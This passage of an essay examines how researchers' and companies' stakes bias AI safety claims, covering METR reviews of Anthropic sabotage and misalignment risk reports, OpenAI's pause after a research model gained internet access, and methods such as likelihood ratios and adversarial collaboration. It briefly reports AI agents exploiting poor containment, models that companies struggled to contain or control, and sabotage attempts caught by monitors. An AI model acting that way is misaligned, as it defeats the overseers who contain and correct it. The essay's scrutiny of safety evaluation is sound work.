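Anthropic, which has bet on training models to behave well, based a new test of its models' behaviour on the Hugging Face attack. It agrees that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its own incidents, but argues that Claude should act well even when other defences fail.

These positions hardly conflict. The attack required both poor containment and agents that would take advantage of it, so each company can stress the cause that its own work addresses. A security company can sell better containment, and an AI developer can improve its training. Each is also likely to know most about the cause it stresses, so knowledge could explain the pattern as well as bias could.

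### Reviews by METR

Companies also invite outsiders to review their written safety arguments. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's, beginning with a pilot in October 2025. In that pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of catastrophic misaligned behaviour at "very low, but not fully negligible". In March 2026, METR reviewed a later report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

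Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it published a less favourable rating while its financial stake in a favourable one was growing.

METR examined two parts of this report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report itself and call their review "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed.

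METR had far more access for the second part, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself and had revised the one for automated research since its previous report.

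According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not surprise them.

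This pair is informative because METR saw much of the private evidence, which makes it less likely that METR was harsher than the company simply because it knew less. Readers can't judge for themselves, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

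METR took no payment for this work, but it has a reason to be lenient, since Anthropic gave it free use of its models and METR needs the company's permission to do such studies again. It may also lean towards strictness, because it exists due to people's worries about dangerous AI. Nobody has measured which influence matters more. Because METR keeps reviewing the same company, its repeated agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence than agreement among several unconnected reviewers would be.

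The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades companies instead of models. Its December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Stuart Russell, one of the graders, signed it. People who think the companies should stop are unlikely to give them top grades for safety. The companies don't grade themselves on the same scale, so the index can't show whether they overrate their own safety.

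### What staff believe and what companies do

A company's employees may disagree with its published safety judgements. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

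Employees know the models better than any outsider. Those who own shares would gain from a release, so if money decided their opinions, they should be reassuring about safety. But Anthropic in particular attracts people who were already worried about AI, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. "Many" could also mean a small fraction of the staff.

Their doubts don't show that the companies' published assessments are dishonest. Anthropic's August report covered models up to mid-July, while Axios described stronger ones in November. The companies' replies to Axios were also less reassuring than one might expect. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

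Actions can be better evidence of a company's concern than statements because they are more expensive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. An eleven-day pause is expensive for a company competing with other developers, but it is also short, and a company that fears regulators or lawsuits might do the same without being very worried about the model.

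OpenAI has since introduced *safety cases*, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company must therefore write down its reasons, which makes mistakes easier to find. But it still has a stake in the conclusion if its own employees write and approve the argument.

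In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. This was one of the complaints behind a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

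The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. When people with opposite bets agree, shared bias is less likely to explain it. But they may have signed for different reasons. A safety researcher may think Anthropic is moving too fast, while an accelerationist may resent its support for regulation and enjoy calling it a hypocrite. The statement is also about the company's conduct, so someone can agree with it without thinking any published risk assessment was wrong.

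Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in full. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if its models are among the best, and listed things it had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting a Californian AI law and placing strict limits on biological questions. He defended dropping the pause commitments on the grounds that the company needed flexibility, and conceded that it could have handled the letter to Congress better. Anthropic's investors would want it to build leading models anyway, so someone with Amodei's stake would find this strategy easy to believe in, though that doesn't make it wrong.

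### Three pairs against one

In four pairs, one side's verdict was clearly more favourable. The developer gave the more favourable verdict in three of them: on Mythos Preview, on Mythos 5 before its release and on the threshold for automated research. The outsider did in the fourth, where OpenAI's tests gave Claude somewhat better results than Anthropic's own. If developers and outsiders were equally likely to give the more favourable verdict, developers would do so in at least three of four pairs about 31% of the time.

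The evidence is weaker than even this comparison suggests. All four pairs concern Anthropic, two of them involve closely related models, and someone else might score them differently. For Mythos 5, the outsider had also seen the model misbehave before judging it, and so had better information as well as a different stake.

The pairs could also understate how far developers in general favour their own models. A company decides whether outsiders can review its models and what they may publish, so one that expected a bad review could refuse. Anthropic has accepted repeated reviews and published some harsh findings about itself. A company that has never allowed a review might overrate its models much more, but there would be no outside verdict to compare with its own.

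## How to correct for a stake in the answer

Few AI models have an outside assessment to compare with the company's own, so most readers see a single claim and have to decide how far to discount it for the claimant's stake. Researchers can also design studies so that a stake influences the result less. Both approaches require first finding out what the stake is.

### Disclosing and coding allegiance

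The simplest remedy is to ask researchers to declare their preferences, but few psychotherapy researchers do. In *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015) found that only 25 of 793 trials by researchers with an allegiance to a particular therapy disclosed it. They also checked 146 meta-analyses of therapy trials. Of these, 107 included a declaration of interests and 108 named their funders, but only 25 mentioned allegiance. In 50, a reviewer had worked on one of the reviewed trials that had an allegiance.

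Researchers seem to regard money as a conflict of interest but belief in a treatment as ordinary expertise. Financial interest and belief often go together. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* points out that people who test a therapy may also earn money from related training courses, manuals and talks. An AI researcher may own shares, which are easy to declare, but may also have built a reputation on ten years of papers about one method, which no standard disclosure form covers.

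Outsiders can instead rate researchers' allegiance consistently from their published work. In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, agreement between two raters' allegiance scores reached 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But a reader who knows about a stake still doesn't know how much to discount the claim. Only six of the 146 meta-analyses tried to control for allegiance.

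### How much to discount an endorsement

A *likelihood ratio* quantifies how much to discount a statement. It is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a new method for detecting deception in language models has a 50% chance of working. If it works, its inventor will say so 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the inventor will still say it works 60% of the time. Out of 200 such methods, 100 work and 100 don't, so inventors endorse 90 that work and 60 that don't. An inventor's endorsement raises the probability that a method works from 50% to only 60% (90 out of 150). An endorsement from an outsider who endorses 70% of working methods and 20% of failures would raise it to about 78% (70 out of 90).

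| Verdict | Probability of this verdict if the method works | If it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works, up or down from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor: "it works" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Outsider: "it works" | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Inventor: "it fails" | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Outsider: "it fails" | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 27% |

The inventor is less credible than the outsider when praising a method, but more credible when reporting that it failed. The inventor rarely condemns a method that works, while the outsider does so 30% of the time, perhaps for lack of skill. Google DeepMind's negative report on its own sparse autoencoders therefore deserves extra weight.

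The extra weight an admission deserves depends on the numbers, though. If the inventor endorsed 80% of failures instead of 60%, an admission would lower the probability only to 33%, and the outsider's verdict would be stronger evidence. An inventor who almost never admits a method's failures has probably not looked hard for them, so an admission may be partly an accident.

Readers can combine verdicts by multiplying the ratios. If the inventor says the method works and the outsider says it fails, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.375, or about 0.56, and the probability falls to 36%. Multiplying is valid only if the two make their mistakes independently, and two people who test a method on the same easy examples will tend to be wrong together.

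The main weakness of this approach is that nobody has measured these rates for AI safety methods. Retests of published methods show how many endorsed methods fail, but the rates also depend on how many failures the inventors recognised and never published. Readers have to guess the ratio, and those who dislike the inventor can pick one that justifies their dislike.

### Balanced teams and fixed methods

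Preventing the distortion is safer than estimating it afterwards. In a balanced therapy trial, each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side, so neither treatment is disadvantaged by having its rival's inventor run it. The trial of binge-eating treatments, which brought rival investigators together, showed no clear allegiance effect.

Machine learning researchers could copy this with little effort by asking supporters of the older method to tune the baseline. The inventors of the new method could then no longer use the most common excuse for a weak baseline, that they didn't know how to do better. This would not correct for a bet that both sides share. Two interpretability teams with rival tools may both want interpretability to work, so the comparison also needs someone who would be content to see a simple linear probe beat both tools.

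Another way to limit the influence of a stake is to settle the methods before anyone sees the results. In a *registered report*, reviewers assess a study's plan, and the journal decides before the results exist whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

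Unpublished failures could explain the whole gap only if they were very common. If 44 of every 100 tests succeeded in both groups and researchers published every success, a published success rate of 96% would mean that they published only about two of the 56 failures. Some researchers probably also adjusted their analyses until the results supported their hypothesis. Others may have chosen the registered format for hypotheses they already doubted, which would explain part of the gap without any bias.

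An AI lab could register in advance its baseline, its tuning budget and the result that would count as failure. An AI company could do the same with a safety threshold, and would then have to explain any later change to it. But registration would not prevent researchers from planning a study that favours their side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argues in *Adversarial Collaboration* that theorists can intuit which experiments will support them and choose those, without hiding any results.

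### Adversarial collaboration

Kahneman's answer was to let an opponent help choose the experiment. He had tried this informally about 40 years before the lecture with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, when they disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a way to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory and the result went against him.

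Kahneman used the phrase "15 IQ point benefit" for people's greater ability to explain away an unwelcome result once they know it. Before the experiment, they reason forwards from their theory and can't see how it could produce that result, so they concede that the test is fair. Afterwards they can work backwards from the result to a slightly altered theory that fits it. They can do this in good faith, so signing an agreement beforehand won't necessarily stop them.

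The largest test of the method so far concerns two theories of consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, whose best-known supporter is Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part.

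In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients.

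| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mostly at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the prefrontal cortex carried little about which way a face was turned |
| How does the brain keep the picture in mind? | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when it appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back; no second burst |
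| Which areas work together? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | No lasting link at the back; a brief link to the front appeared only on a second measure |

Each theory failed a prediction its own supporters had approved. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the two bursts that workspace theory predicted, although the same method detected them elsewhere in the brain.

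The collaboration was designed to keep the theories' supporters from collecting or analysing the data, but the separation was incomplete. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Melanie Boly both as a supporter of integrated information theory and as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients' brains.

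The supporters show little sign of having changed their minds. Tononi's side replied that the missing link might exist at lower frequencies than the study had specified, and that few electrodes lay in the relevant visual areas. The second point is true, since there were 12 electrodes there and 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But both sides had approved the frequencies beforehand, so the first looks like the kind of after-the-fact explanation Kahneman described.

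In lecture slides from the Collège de France (2026), Dehaene still argues that the prefrontal cortex contains a code for what people consciously perceive. This is only weak evidence that he is stubborn, because the study did find some information there about what people perceive, and he bases his argument in the slides on other experiments. Oscar Ferrante, the study's first author, told The Transmitter (2025) that people "rarely, if never, change their mind" and that the study had not aimed to change the two theorists' minds.

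The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times (2025) that the best one can hope for is that other people change their minds. But onlookers had stakes too. Hakwan Lau, who has a rival theory, reviewed the paper unfavourably. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Lau may be right that the study did not test the theories' central claims. Nobody has measured whether neutral scientists changed their minds.

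Participants in other collaborations report more movement. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 researchers from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. None said that the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. It would be surprising if none of the 29 had been on the losing side, although mixed results could leave both sides feeling partly right. People who lost badly may have ignored the survey, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

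Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. Some of the neutral arbiters had watched each side propose methods that would have produced confident and contradictory results if its opponents had not been there. Adversarial collaboration may therefore improve the evidence more than it changes the adversaries' opinions. The 2023 AI-risk collaboration similarly identified useful test questions but barely narrowed the gap between the sides.

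The time it takes is a bigger problem in AI. The consciousness project began in March 2018 and published its main results in April 2025. OpenAI had not released its first GPT model when the project began, so a seven-year test of language models begun then would have studied systems that nobody still used. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* adds that each project covers only a few of more than two dozen theories. A test that every side can accept may also concern only a peripheral prediction, as *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* concedes about a related collaboration.

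Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates to Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* suggests that each side should also state how confident it is in a prediction and how central the prediction is to its theory. Observers could then calculate how far a result should shift their own views. Suppose LeCun's supporters gave a language-model robot a 30% chance of clearing an unfamiliar table by a certain date, and their opponents gave it 90%. A success would favour the opponents by a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who started out evenly split between the two sides would move to 75% in the opponents' favour, however the losing side explained the result afterwards.

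### Retests and the objection from skill

Outsiders can retest a method without the inventor's agreement. Such retests have corrected more claims about AI safety methods than any other remedy, including the claims for all 13 image-classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues retested. But the inventor can always reply that the outsiders lacked the necessary skill.

Kahneman once made this reply on behalf of the psychologist John Bargh. A former student wanted to repeat Bargh's famous experiment in which people walked more slowly after reading words connected with old age. Kahneman advised her not to try, because she would fail. He believed such experiments took a special directorial skill that Bargh had but he and the student lacked. By the time of the lecture, he thought this had probably been a mistake. Other researchers failed to repeat the experiment, and he publicly retracted a chapter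 that relied on this kind of research.

He had also proposed testing the objection with a "daisy chain", in which laboratories that all believe in an effect each pick their favourite result. Laboratory B repeats A's experiment, C repeats B's, and so on. If believers with the right skills can't reproduce each other's results, lack of skill doesn't explain the failure. A failed chain is more informative than a successful one, because sceptics may still suspect a shared bias when the results are reproduced.

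Interpretability teams could do this with little effort, because they already publish code and study some of the same models. OpenAI and Anthropic came close when they tested each other's models. Retesting an unreleased model still requires the company's permission.

### Averaging forecasts

Nobody can retest a forecast for 2035, so people often average many forecasts and hope that the biases from researchers' stakes cancel out. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 70 work on language models and expect human-level AI in 2030, 20 work on world models and expect it in 2045, and 10 combine neural networks with explicit rules and expect it in 2035.

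Counting everyone equally gives an average of 2033.5. That average depends on how many people joined each camp, which may reflect salaries, fashion or earlier beliefs. If many people chose to work on language models because they were already optimistic, the average will reflect that optimism even if everyone answers honestly. Surveying more researchers from the same field would make the average look more precise without correcting this bias.

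Weighting each camp equally gives an average of about 2036.7, but this isn't neutral either. It gives each of the ten researchers in the smallest camp seven times as much influence as a language-model researcher. The average also depends on how researchers are divided into camps. If the world-model camp split into two over a technical dispute, the average would move to 2038.75 even if nobody changed their forecast.

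The right weight for each camp depends on how much its members share the same errors. If those errors have a correlation of ρ, *n* people count as about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At ρ = 0, everyone counts in full and the average is 2033.5. At ρ = 0.05, the camps of 70, 20 and ten people count as about 16, ten and seven, which moves the average to 2035.7. At ρ = 0.5, each camp counts as about two people, so the result is nearly the same as weighting the camps equally.

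People who read the same papers and use the same models probably share many errors, so the true figure is likely to be closer to the average by camp. But averaging by camp assumes the camps are equally well informed. If the language-model researchers know something the others don't, they deserve more weight, and the survey answers alone can't show whether they do.

### Track records and bets

Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy would reward knowledge whatever its source, but it would require far more scored forecasts than most experts have made. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always gives them a 70% chance while another gives them 50%. Their Brier scores will average 0.21 and 0.25, but on a single question either may do better by luck. It would take about 165 independent questions to have an 80% chance of telling the two forecasters apart.

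The 2022 forecasting tournament had scored only 38 questions by 2025, and only four were about AI. The head of an AI company may make two or three dated forecasts a year. A track record this short can show that someone is wildly wrong, but it can't be used to rank serious forecasters. And skill at forecasting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

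A public bet raises the penalty for getting a single forecast wrong. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that science would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes how Koch conceded on stage in New York and handed over a bottle of Madeira. The bet had a deadline and an opponent who would remember it, which most forecasts lack. But Koch conceded only that the discovery had not come by the deadline, and he was one of the supporters of integrated information theory in the study published two years later.

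The odds someone accepts can also show how confident they are. A person who is 90% sure should be willing to risk nearly $900 to win $100. But a founder with a billion dollars in shares could lose $10,000 and consider it cheap advertising. The founder might even bet against their own forecast as insurance, because the bet would pay out when the shares had collapsed. Bets are also a poor test of forecasts that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

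### The case against correcting

Some therapy researchers object to correcting for allegiance at all. On this view, Dragioti and colleagues note, statistical correction may itself introduce bias.

Advocates of a method may also have the relevant evidence about it, so correcting for their allegiance can make an estimate worse. Suppose a monitoring method catches 90% of sabotage attempts by large models but only 50% by small ones. Laboratories with large models try it, like the results and become its advocates, while laboratories with small models lose interest and remain neutral. A reviewer who treats the advocates' higher figure as bias and adjusts it to what the neutral laboratories found will report 50%, which is far too low for the large models that matter most.

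Correcting for a stake can also be unfair to people who are already careful. If readers take two years off every company's forecast, they make an honest forecast less accurate, and a forecaster who expects the adjustment can exaggerate to cancel it out. Experts who dismissed Demis Hassabis's claim about a Millennium Prize problem because of his stake ended up further from the truth.

This objection is strong against fixed discounts but weak against remedies that produce new evidence. An independent retest on large models would have confirmed the 90%, and a method that is really better would still beat a well-tuned baseline. So it makes sense to fund retests first, and to use a likelihood ratio only when no retest is possible. Even then, a reader should consider what the advocate might know before estimating how often the advocate would be wrong.

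### The missing study

Nobody has yet measured whether AI researchers' forecasts follow their research bets. Existing surveys group people by field or employer, and don't follow individuals through a change of approach. A study that could tell bias, selection and knowledge apart might work as follows:

1. Supporters of rival approaches agree on how to code research bets, and on which way each bet should push the answer to each question. They register both before collecting any forecasts.
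2. An assistant removes names and predictions from each researcher's papers. Two coders who have not seen the forecasts then score the researcher's commitment to each approach from 0 to 5. Someone who invented an approach and runs a company based on it would score 5.
3. The researchers forecast every three months. They also say, in confidence, what shares they own and what they believed when they chose their approach.
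4. Halfway through, everyone studies the same new evidence and forecasts again.
5. The team keeps following people who change field, employer or approach, including those who leave AI, and scores every forecast that comes due.

*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* is a good model for the coding, and its raters also worked without seeing the results. The coding would miss some company staff because they publish little, so the team would need to ask them directly what they work on.

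The number of people required depends on the size of the effect. The average correlation in therapy research, 0.262, is a reasonable starting point. Statisticians first convert a correlation *r* into a quantity whose random error is easier to handle:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)) = ½ ln(1.262 ÷ 0.738) ≈ 0.268

The random error in *z* has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3) for a sample of *n* people. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true value must lie another 0.84 beyond it:

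*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.268)² + 3 ≈ 112

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already includes 76 computer scientists and 76 industry employees, so the first stage is feasible. But if the effect in AI is half as large, the same calculation puts the number of people needed at about 455.

A study of researchers who change their bets would need a larger group. If one researcher in ten changes approach each year, a team would have to follow about 370 people to observe 112 changes over three years. Forecasts that moved before the change would point to selection. Forecasts that moved afterwards would point to knowledge if they became more accurate, and to bias if they didn't.

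Someone may change their mind months before resigning and not admit it, even in a confidential survey, so the most informative cases would be people who had to move, for example because their employer closed a laboratory or reassigned the whole team. Some questions also need to be ones where fast progress would count against the optimists' own method, so that rapid improvement alone doesn't make them look knowledgeable.
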